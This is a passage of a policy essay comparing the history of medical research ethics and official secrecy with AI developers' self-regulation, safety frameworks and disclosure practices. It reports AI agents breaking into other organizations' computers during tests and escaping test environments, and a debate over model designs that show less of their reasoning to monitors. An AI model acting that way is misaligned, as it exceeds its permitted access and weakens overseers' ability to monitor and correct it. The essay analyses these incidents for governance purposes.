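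Two years later a Defense Department lawyer, Stephen Jackson, advised the department to adopt the Code's principles in full. An official on one of the department's medical committees complained that a written policy "would focus unnecessary attention on the legal aspects of the subject". But in February 1953 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, approved the Code as policy for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. He required written consent and made researchers submit each experiment to the civilian secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, which took the final decision away from doctors, at least on paper.

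In 1961 administrators at Harvard Medical School noticed that the Army's research contracts now included a clause that essentially repeated the Nuremberg Code. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, wrote that the Code had been conceived in response to Nazi atrocities and was "not necessarily pertinent to or adequate for" American medical research. He also doubted that sick people could understand complex medical information. He took the matter to the school's administrative board in 1962, and Henry Beecher, a board member, agreed to write a statement of Harvard's own principles. His statement relied less on the subject's consent than on the relationship between patient and doctor. Beecher and his colleagues soon persuaded the Army to accept Harvard's principles in place of the Code.

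Gardella had a point about sick people. When the Advisory Committee interviewed hundreds of patients in the 1990s, it found that their understanding of research varied but most trusted doctors and hospitals. A signature gives little protection to a patient who trusts the doctor and doesn't follow the explanation. But Harvard's remedy relied even more on the doctor, whom such a patient is least able to check.

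The episode also shows how much bargaining power experts have. The Army was paying for the research and could have insisted on the clause, but presumably it wanted Harvard's work more.

### Beecher's twenty-two examples

Four years later Beecher published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its 22 examples, which included Willowbrook, came from major medical journals, and according to the National Academies he called them "unethical or questionably ethical studies". In the first, doctors had withheld penicillin from 109 servicemen with streptococcal infections, although specialists knew it could prevent rheumatic fever, and two of the men developed the disease.

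He also tried to estimate how common unethical studies were. He reviewed 100 consecutive studies of human subjects published in 1964 in a single journal, which he called excellent, and 12 seemed to him unethical. He added that the situation would be serious even if only a quarter of those 12, or 3 in 100, really were. One man judging from published articles in one journal can't give us a reliable figure. Still, a good journal had presumably chosen better work than average.

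The researchers in these cases described their methods openly in print, and editors and referees who understood the science approved the articles. All of these people had the expertise that the argument for self-government relies on, but it did not help the subjects.

Beecher thought consent was worth pursuing but hard to obtain fully, because patients who trust their doctor will agree to almost anything. He wrote that the more reliable safeguard was "an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator". He also thought journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained data. Both remedies rely on the profession to police itself, and he did not name the researchers he criticized.

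Beecher's position is odd, because he had just shown how often responsible people failed. He probably believed that most of the offenders were thoughtless or ambitious rather than wicked, and that better-trained doctors would behave better. That may be true, but patients can't tell in advance whether their doctor is conscientious.

The profession also did not reliably shun researchers involved in abuses. In 1964 newspapers reported that researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had injected elderly patients with cancerous cells. The researchers said they had obtained consent, but many of the patients were incapacitated or spoke no English, and nobody had told the others that the cells were cancerous. The lead researcher, Chester Southam, went through a disciplinary hearing. According to the notes to the Advisory Committee's report, on a US Department of Energy website,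 the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and later president. His colleagues may have been honoring his science despite the scandal, but if so, they did not think it disqualified him from leading them.

### Why the government turned to committees

Few medical departments had any procedure that could have stopped Southam. In the early 1960s the Law-Medicine Research Institute at Boston University asked departments of medicine how they supervised research on people. Only nine of the 52 that answered had a formal written procedure. Departments without one had less reason to reply, so the true share may have been smaller.

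*Clinical Bioethics at NIH* recounts that the press exposed several troubling studies between 1963 and 1967. The National Institutes of Health had paid for the Brooklyn study, so the scandal also implicated the government. In February 1966 Surgeon General William Stewart required institutions applying for Public Health Service grants to have the researcher's judgment reviewed by "a committee of his institutional associates" before the work began. The committee was to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the balance of risks and benefits.

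Stewart's policy accepted that reviewers had to understand medicine, but it rejected the idea that a researcher could be trusted to judge his own experiment. Review by colleagues was a compromise, because they knew enough to follow the protocol and had less at stake in it than the researcher who had written it. The government also had no staff to review thousands of projects, and a federal official in Washington would have known little about a particular hospital's patients.

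The institution still chose the committee's members and largely decided what counted as acceptable risk or adequate explanation. Officials later defended this flexibility by saying that the professions they funded understood terms such as "risk" and "informed consent" differently. But the institution also received the grant, and reviewers might need the researcher's vote on their own projects the following year. Critics complained into the 1970s that the committees represented academic scientists well but hardly represented research subjects.

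Peer approval was also no guarantee of a good decision. The military commission that let Krugman carry on at Willowbrook understood hepatitis perfectly well.

Unlike under Ivy's rules and Harvard's principles, an institution that refused to set up a committee under the policy could lose its federal money. The Atomic Energy Commission had shown that rules without such a penalty could go largely unknown. It set out strict consent rules in two letters in 1947, but Moreno found that when an information officer at its Los Alamos laboratory asked about its policies in 1951, people there knew of them only vaguely.

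### "Industry can roughly get it right"

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made both claims about AI in an interview on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, and that no one in government could get the rules right. He thought the industry could get them roughly right and the government could then put a regulatory structure around them. He also wanted the main companies to agree not to race to the bottom on safety.

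Schmidt was not against all regulation, and his view of the government was largely accurate at the time, but it soon became outdated. Later that year the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which hires researchers to test frontier models. METR and Redwood Research are also outside the industry, and they understood OpenAI's agents well enough to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

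In the same month as Schmidt's interview, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued instead that the limits and goals of the most powerful systems should be decided democratically, with strong public oversight, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They did not want similar standards applied to much weaker technology. On this view, experts know best how to build a system, but that does not entitle them to decide what it should be for.

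A year later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned. Two days after leaving, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Leike had the expertise that Schmidt thought outsiders lacked, and he was disputing the restraint claim. A departing employee can have a grievance, and his statement gives no measurements. But anyone who argues that only experts understand AI should give particular weight to an insider's testimony, and can't dismiss him as an outsider because he has just left.

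Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence safely, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They meant that developers must learn by experience, and they were probably right. But their reply also weakens the claim that experts should govern themselves because they know more, and it does so where that claim matters most. A surgeon's authority rests on thousands of earlier operations with known results. AI researchers know far more than anyone else about training models, but by their leaders' own account nobody yet has an established method of keeping very powerful ones under control, so outsiders are less far behind on that question.

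### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of rules that a developer publishes for itself, covering which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The developer promises that if tests show a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, it will put certain protections in place before going further.

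With these documents, the developers are well ahead of the medical departments in the Boston survey, most of which had nothing in writing. The rules are specific enough for an outsider to complain that a company has broken them, and because they are public, anyone can compare successive versions. Those comparisons are the best evidence we have about the restraint claim.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met each condition.

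The reasoning behind the clause works for some dangers, such as misuse, but not for loss of control. If a rival's unprotected model already explains how to attack a power grid, a criminal can use that model, so OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people than before and still inconveniences honest customers. But if a rival's agents are liable to escape their test environment, OpenAI's agents are no less dangerous as a result, and there are now two sets of agents that may get out. The July break-in was a loss-of-control failure. A clause limited to misuse would be much easier to defend.

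Anthropic made a larger change. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped its original pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

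There is a decent case for the change. If Anthropic paused alone while a careless company passed it, the world might be no safer, and an honest, weaker promise is better than one a company knows it won't keep. Anthropic also made the change publicly. However, if Amodei's estimate of how close the leading companies are is right, the condition for pausing will seldom hold unless a few months counts as a significant lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it does.

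The old pledge mattered most in a close race, when competition would tempt any company to skip precautions. The new rule removes the obligation in a close race and keeps it when pausing requires little sacrifice.

Since then, Anthropic has held back Mythos and put off its next training run, though nothing in its revised policy seems to have forced it to do either while the race was this close. That is real evidence for the restraint claim, and the company gave something up by doing so. But it is evidence about the people who now run Anthropic, much as a kind doctor's conduct at Harvard in 1962 was evidence about that doctor. An outsider can't tell from the policy what the company will do next year, with shareholders it did not have in February.

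### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally binding.

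An external auditor is an improvement on a framework that the developer alone interprets. But even the surgeon general's mild 1966 policy, which left most of the judgment to the institution's own people, allowed the government to withhold grants as a penalty. A company that signs the accord and then ignores its auditor breaks no law.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had described this problem two weeks earlier in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without standards to measure against, a way to tell people outside the company about a failed check, and a duty on the company to fix what they find. Otherwise, the tests may turn into a "checkbox exercise". She pointed to finance and aviation, where outside assessments have repeatedly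 shown their limits.

The industry has also discussed a body with stronger powers. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about creating one to test models before release. The financial authority is a private body that regulates stockbrokers and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business. An AI organization that copied its expert staff but not its power to punish would lack the part of the model that restrains companies.

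Elon Musk suggested that developers should test one another's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. This has an advantage over the 1966 committees, whose members had a reason to be lenient with their colleagues. Competitors have the knowledge to find a fault and a strong incentive to announce it, though they may also exaggerate it or learn something valuable while looking. A 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models showed that such testing is possible.

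### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In a November 30 post, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey, or what would happen to one that didn't.

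OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

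A single number is attractive for governance because a reviewer can compute it without trusting the developer's opinion, provided the reviewer has the model and picks the passage. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has also begun publishing its own scores, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure. A developer can lower the score by training on the test passages. Later reinforcement learning, or better tools, can make an agent much more effective without improving its predictions of text. Perplexity also ranks models against one another, while OpenAI's principle concerns how far they exceed people. OpenAI proposes to use the score alongside other evaluations. It says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, but nobody has said who will judge that.

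Altman seems to see that part of the question isn't technical. He wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and said it was not a natural position for him to be excited about. On this point he has moved far from Schmidt's position, or perhaps back to his own from 2023. But society can't decide this through an agreement made only by AI companies.

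The companies may not be able to make such an agreement without the government anyway. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for more cooperation between developers, such as joint testing, reporting accidents to one another and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. He finds that fear of antitrust law may deter them, even if it is exaggerated. American agencies' published guidelines on when competitors could collaborate applied only until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

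Felstead lists output restrictions among the legal concerns, and a shared limit on capability looks a lot like one. Antitrust law is rightly suspicious of such agreements, because a cartel is also a group of industry experts who have agreed to hold back, and its customers pay higher prices as a result. Someone outside the group has to look at the terms to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

### What the developers can say in reply

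The developers' best reply is that qualified reviewers are scarce. The companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and they pay far more than a government or a charity can. Even METR and Redwood needed AI agents to help them read the logs of the break-in. A regulator that can't follow the evidence may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and in either case the public will think that somebody competent has checked. But this shortage is a reason to fund reviewers rather than go without them, because nobody can become expert in systems they never get to examine. Outsiders lack access mainly because developers haven't given it to them, so developers are partly responsible for the ignorance they cite.

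Rules also become outdated quickly. An inspector trained on 2023 models would have had little idea what to look for in a swarm of agents that break into other companies' computers. A law written three years ago to require specific tests would now make companies run useless ones. Medicine had a milder version of this problem. The Code's requirement of the subject's own consent, taken literally, would have ended research on children's diseases, so later rules had to allow parents to give permission.

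The parts of the medical rules that lasted were mostly about procedure. The surgeon general's policy required someone other than the researcher to approve the work in advance. It named no drug or technique, and it made as much sense for gene therapy as it had for penicillin. A rule requiring a developer to report a break-in by its own agents, or to let a reviewer see the test results before a release, would likewise not have gone out of date between 2023 and 2026.

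The reply's last point is that voluntary rules came first. In 2023 no American law required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks anyway. Lawmakers in California and New York have since drawn on those frameworks. Ivy's rules also passed from a doctors' association to the Nuremberg judges and then to the Pentagon. In both cases, regulators starting from nothing would probably have written worse rules.

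This supports giving experts a large part in writing the rules, but it is little evidence that they will follow them. In 1931 the German interior ministry issued standards for medical research that, according to ACHRE, were more detailed than the Nuremberg Code and required consent for research on the sick as well as the healthy. Ivy brought them up twice on the witness stand. German doctors had these standards when the war began, but those who worked in the camps ignored them with the approval of the state.

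OpenAI itself no longer asks the government to leave it alone. By mid-September it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to accept embedded evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. OpenAI would not need such a law if it were confident that the whole industry would restrain itself.

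## The argument for secrecy

An embedded evaluator can judge only what the company lets her see, and a company has good reasons to keep some things from outsiders. People who withhold information usually do so for one or more of these reasons:

- Security: an enemy or a criminal could use it to do harm.
- Competition: a rival could use it to catch up or pull ahead.
- Exposure: the public would object, or the people harmed would sue.

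A restaurant owner keeps her alarm code from burglars, her sauce recipe from a competing restaurant, and a report of rats in the kitchen from her customers. The customers lose nothing by not knowing the code and little by not knowing the recipe, unless one of them is allergic to an ingredient, but they need to know about the rats.

Hiding facts because they would cause outrage also protects the other four arguments from scrutiny. Those arguments depend on questions of fact: whether the work was necessary, whether a rival was close, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the experts restrained themselves. Somebody who hides the facts is asking to be believed without evidence. Nobody could check the case for MKUltra, for example, after Helms had its files destroyed.

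Security can justify secrecy, so it is also a plausible excuse when the real reason is different. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason is the real one. The plutonium injections are an exception, because officials wrote down their reasons and the government eventually released the documents.

### The plutonium papers

The injections took place between April 1945 and July 1947 at hospitals in Rochester, Oak Ridge, Chicago and San Francisco, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) accepted that concern for national security and worker safety had motivated the doctors, and that the results still benefit nuclear workers. But it called the experiments unethical because the doctors had deceived the patients and used them as mere means to an end.

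ACHRE accepted that national security may have required hiding the names of classified substances during the war. But in December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a paper on two of the Chicago patients. He argued that it contained nothing beyond what the official guide already allowed scientists to disclose.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Manhattan Project a few days later and soon overruled him. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who, on February 28, 1947, called the paper the "most dangerous" document. He thought its "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public. He thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent, but the paper did not mention consent, and without the right documents the agencies faced "a devastating lawsuit".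 By the end of March the AEC had reclassified the paper.

In July an official at the Argonne laboratory asked again for permission to release this paper. The laboratory's directors of biology and health believed that releasing it and a report on a California patient would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused because the papers described experiments in which doctors had given the substance for reasons other than treatment. That could anger the public, but it had no bearing on what an enemy could learn.

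In 1950 the Los Alamos scientist Wright Langham and the Rochester doctors wrote a report on the plutonium work as a whole. Safety procedures for plutonium came to rely on it. But the AEC limited its circulation, and the public could not get it until 1971, so the secrecy also hid the best evidence in the doctors' favor.

### The memorandum of April 1947

On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned these decisions into a general instruction. He told the agency's Oak Ridge office to classify as "secret", and not release, any document that mentioned experiments on people and might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He then wrote that the general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, according to a transcription of the memorandum by the blogger Valtin (2012).

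At least one patient received plutonium after that. Elmer Allen, the last of the 18, received it in San Francisco in July 1947. Two doctors attested that they had told him the procedure was experimental and that he had agreed, the form of record the AEC had asked for in April. ACHRE thought it unlikely that anyone had told him he could not expect to benefit.

Officials applied the secrecy rule even to routine checks on workers and to accidental exposures until a colonel told them that only deliberate experiments had to be secret. Insurance and public relations staff also reviewed medical papers before release, at least until April 1949, though insurance staff were poorly placed to judge whether a paper would help the Soviet Union. In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed that papers on certain subjects should be unclassified if, among other conditions, they would not cause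 "mass hysteria" or claims against the commission.

In a footnote, ACHRE gives the best defense of these officials, which is that some of them may have believed that damage to public opinion was itself a danger to national security. In 1947 a reasonable person could have feared that a scandal would make the weapons program lose workers or funding. But on this view any embarrassment to an important program becomes a security matter, and the people who would be embarrassed decide what is important. The Krupp tribunal objected for the same reason to a state judging its own emergency.

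### Secret rules

In 1947, the year of the AEC's two letters on consent, one of its medical boards secretly used similar rules to decide which past experiments the commission could declassify. Experiments that did not meet the conditions had to stay secret.

Suppose an agency has run 20 experiments, 12 with consent and 8 without. Under this rule, a reader of the medical journals finds only the 12 with consent and wrongly concludes that the agency always asks, even if every paper she reads is accurate. The rule was meant to protect patients, but it also kept readers from learning about patients who had been mistreated.

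The Pentagon also kept secret Defense Secretary Charles Wilson's memorandum of February 26, 1953, which adopted the Nuremberg Code, and the discussions that led to it. Research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare involved real secrets, but an enemy who read the requirement for written consent would have learned only that American researchers had to obtain it. Keeping the rule secret meant that soldiers who didn't know about it couldn't complain when researchers broke it.

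In 1951 a presidential order limited classification to matters of national security, and officials then found informal ways to keep other information quiet. That year the surgeon general of the Air Force sent out conclusions about radiation exposure with a note that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) describes researchers who collected milk and human urine downwind of bomb tests and called this a nutritional study. Another group found that the radiation limits for government workers were too lax, and officials tried to keep the finding secret for fear of a "shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

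Secrecy also meant the public couldn't rely on what officials said, even when they were honest. In a 1950 letter, a government official denied that experiments of this kind existed. When the letter came to light, Jonathan Moreno, who worked for the Advisory Committee, said the official was either misinformed or covering up, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation*.

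### What the committee concluded about motive

The committee concluded that the plutonium injections were kept secret out of fear of lawsuits and public reaction, not for national security. Patients, families and the public learned nothing until the 1970s. Even then, in 1973, AEC officials who wanted to follow up on the survivors misled the survivors' doctors and relatives by saying that the studies concerned past medical treatment.

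ACHRE judged the wider record less harshly. It found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and it thought some secrecy was merited in many cases. In those cases, the usual failure was that nobody ended the secrecy. In 1945 a committee led by the physicist Richard Tolman had advised that disclosure was in the nation's long-run interest, and it defined the long run as years, not decades. But officials mostly left secret papers secret, and often failed to make sure that records existed from which people could later work out their own exposure.

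AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation probably did less damage than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. This is an opinion, since lost trust and cancer can't be measured in the same units, but the committee had spent a year and a half reading the records. The officials of 1947 had wanted to avoid paying damages, but the committee's draft recommended compensation in cases where the government had hidden information to escape embarrassment or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coming Clean After Decades of Dirty Science*.

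### What AI developers have good reason to hide

Revealing some of AI companies' secrets would help people do harm. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Test questions about dangerous biology may contain instructions that a poisoner could use. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a computer system helps criminals until somebody fixes the flaw. AI companies are probably also targets of spying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

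These reasons justify keeping specific items secret for specific periods. The weights need protection for as long as the model is dangerous, but the account of the break-in needs protection only until the flaw is fixed. A developer can also black out a dangerous passage and publish the rest. Anthropic (2025) did this with a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. The report, which the company's own policy did not rely on, came out with a review by METR.

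Developers also decide what goes into the unredacted part. In a September essay on his own website, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and he gave this as a reason for embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights the line because a long report can still be incomplete. The AEC's declassified papers may have been accurate and detailed too.

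Researchers have begun to measure what developers leave out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with one another and with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three reports were published in spring 2025 and were among the most detailed available. Each included useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on sample test questions and on the conditions under which testers tried to draw out a model's abilities.

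A developer might withhold sample questions for security. It is harder to see the danger in describing how hard the testers tried, and readers need that description because a low score means little if the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools. Companies also differ in what they disclose, and if one can publish a detail without harm, its competitors need a special reason for leaving it out.

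*Audit Cards* (2025) covers AI evaluation reports more generally and finds that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access to the model they had. Disclosing that an auditor owns shares in the company being audited would not help an enemy build a weapon. Both papers describe 2025, and practice may have improved since. Neither covers what happens before a release, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that outsiders still see little of how companies use their most capable models internally.

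### How long the public waited in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how long a developer can take to tell the public that its model has broken into somebody else's computers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer announced it | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| Claude at three organizations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic had gone back over its old test runs |
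| Gemini at three companies | May | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal* had asked |

The OpenAI dates come from the company's August technical report and Fortune's coverage of the incident. The April date for Claude comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press also reported in September on OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

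A gap like this includes the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. OpenAI realized on July 20 that the intruders were probably its own agents and said so the next day. Most of its delay therefore came from not noticing, even though the victim had already noticed that week. Anthropic seems to have missed its earliest case for about three months. A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, so the delay in noticing came from poor monitoring.

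Google took the longest, about four months. If it learned of the break-ins only in September, it had the same monitoring problem as Anthropic. If it knew in May, it said nothing until a newspaper asked. A company needs some time to establish the facts, warn the victims and let them fix the vulnerability, but that probably shouldn't take four months.

Disclosure can also come with a favorable interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its break-ins were best understood as a result of a "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim the company later walked back. The tests were misconfigured, and that may well have been most of the explanation. But members of Congress could hardly have checked whether it was the full explanation, because they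 didn't have the logs.

Anthropic had also been privately circulating a draft federal bill. According to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, it would have barred states from requiring developers to publish their safety tests or report incidents. After the draft leaked, the company said it would rewrite the part that would override state law.

### Staff who talk

Employees can fill some of the gaps that official reports leave, if they are free to speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement also prohibited any mention of its existence. Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares and was embarrassed by it, and he said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released most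 former employees from the promise.

Neither security nor competition explains terms like these, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects weights and trade secrets. A ban on criticism also covers opinions based on public facts, and those opinions would not help a spy.

The dispute of October 2026 is much harder to judge because it involves a real trade secret. It mostly concerns the internal design, or architecture, of OpenAI's models. Today's reasoning models work through problems in a written chain of thought, which people can read to see what a model is trying to do. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that during the summer some employees of AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

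Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid this change. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a similar one. Balesni says he removed OpenAI's secrets from it and shared it with Greenblatt with the company's permission. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race toward models that nobody could monitor.

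OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages with the outside researcher OpenAI suspected. On October 1 the company fired all three.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's account at length. The company said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

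The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, even though "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, through access she had asked the company to remove. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

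OpenAI's account may be true. Its designs are very valuable to competitors, someone may well have leaked one, and using an unapproved messaging app to talk to an outsider would worry a security team. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the three meetings happened at the same time. That is suspicious, but a company that has just finished a leak inquiry might also act on all its results at once. The privacy OpenAI cites mainly protects the three researchers, who have complained publicly that they never got a written explanation. The company could have other reasons for silence, such as protecting a witness. If so, it could show the evidence in confidence to someone both sides trust.

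Korbak feared OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. It did not pull back entirely. In October it said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood embedded in the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organizations. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever account is true, because nobody outside the inquiry knows what the three did that an employee must not do. He wants companies to publish rules on how staff may talk to auditors. The secret consent rules of the 1950s had a similar defect, because the people they affected could not read them.

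### Designs that outsiders can't see

Competition is a good reason to keep a model's architecture secret, but that secrecy may also hide a safety risk, because architecture helps determine whether people can read the model's reasoning. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from METR office space and internal tools. It has told employees to share information with them, except for some categories that it says have a high risk of leaking, including architectures. OpenAI likewise wanted to keep its intellectual property from the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face incident.

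METR can still test whether a finished model's written reasoning matches its behavior, but it may learn late that a company has chosen a design with less reasoning to read. Secrecy also makes it harder for the companies to stop one another. OpenAI and the researchers it fired agree that keeping models monitorable takes a commitment from the whole industry. If no company lets anyone inspect its designs, each has to wonder whether the others have already switched to more powerful and more opaque ones, which gives it a reason to switch first. An evaluator who could see all the designs, but report only whether each one kept its reasoning readable, would remove that suspicion without revealing how to build any of them.

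### What the companies disclosed without being asked

Unlike the AEC in 1947, the developers have also published information that no law or journalist forced them to release. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in recorded warnings that the company had missed, and the company has since begun to share more about cases in which its models behave badly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

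Data about training progress is a clearer case because it is commercially valuable. In November, Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) back to GPT-3.5. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a competitor can learn from the curve how fast a company is improving.

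Two companies that had long kept these loss curves private released them within weeks of each other, and neither seems to think it lost by doing so. Competition gives each company a reason to keep its secrets while the others keep theirs, but much less reason once they all disclose together. A rule requiring all developers to publish the same data at the same time would therefore hurt each of them less than it might fear from publishing alone. This is an easy case, because a falling loss curve makes a company look good. A harder test would be whether the companies would release a dated list of their models' break-ins.

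### If the rivals already had it

A reader can sort most of these secrets by asking whether the company would still withhold the information if every rival already had it. Rivals here include spies and criminals as well as competitors, because a fact that Chinese intelligence knows may still be new to a poisoner. If the company would then release the information, it was keeping the secret for security or competition. If it still would not, it probably fears exposure, unless the information includes private details about someone else, such as a patient's name.

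The plutonium paper comes close to a real test of this question. People who knew the security rules had twice found nothing in the papers that needed protection, and the AEC still refused to release them. The argument for secrecy doesn't justify OpenAI's 2024 ban on criticism either, because the ban covered facts that were already public. Rivals gain nothing from learning that an auditor has a conflict of interest. Once the victims have had time to repair the damage, rivals also gain nothing from learning only that a model broke into three companies.

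Secrecy protects a company's competitive position only if its rivals don't already have the information. Model weights and architectures meet that test, but this shows only that the competitive worry is genuine. Outsiders may still need to know about risks, as a customer with an allergy needs to know what is in a secret sauce, so a reviewer bound to confidentiality should be able to examine what the company keeps secret.

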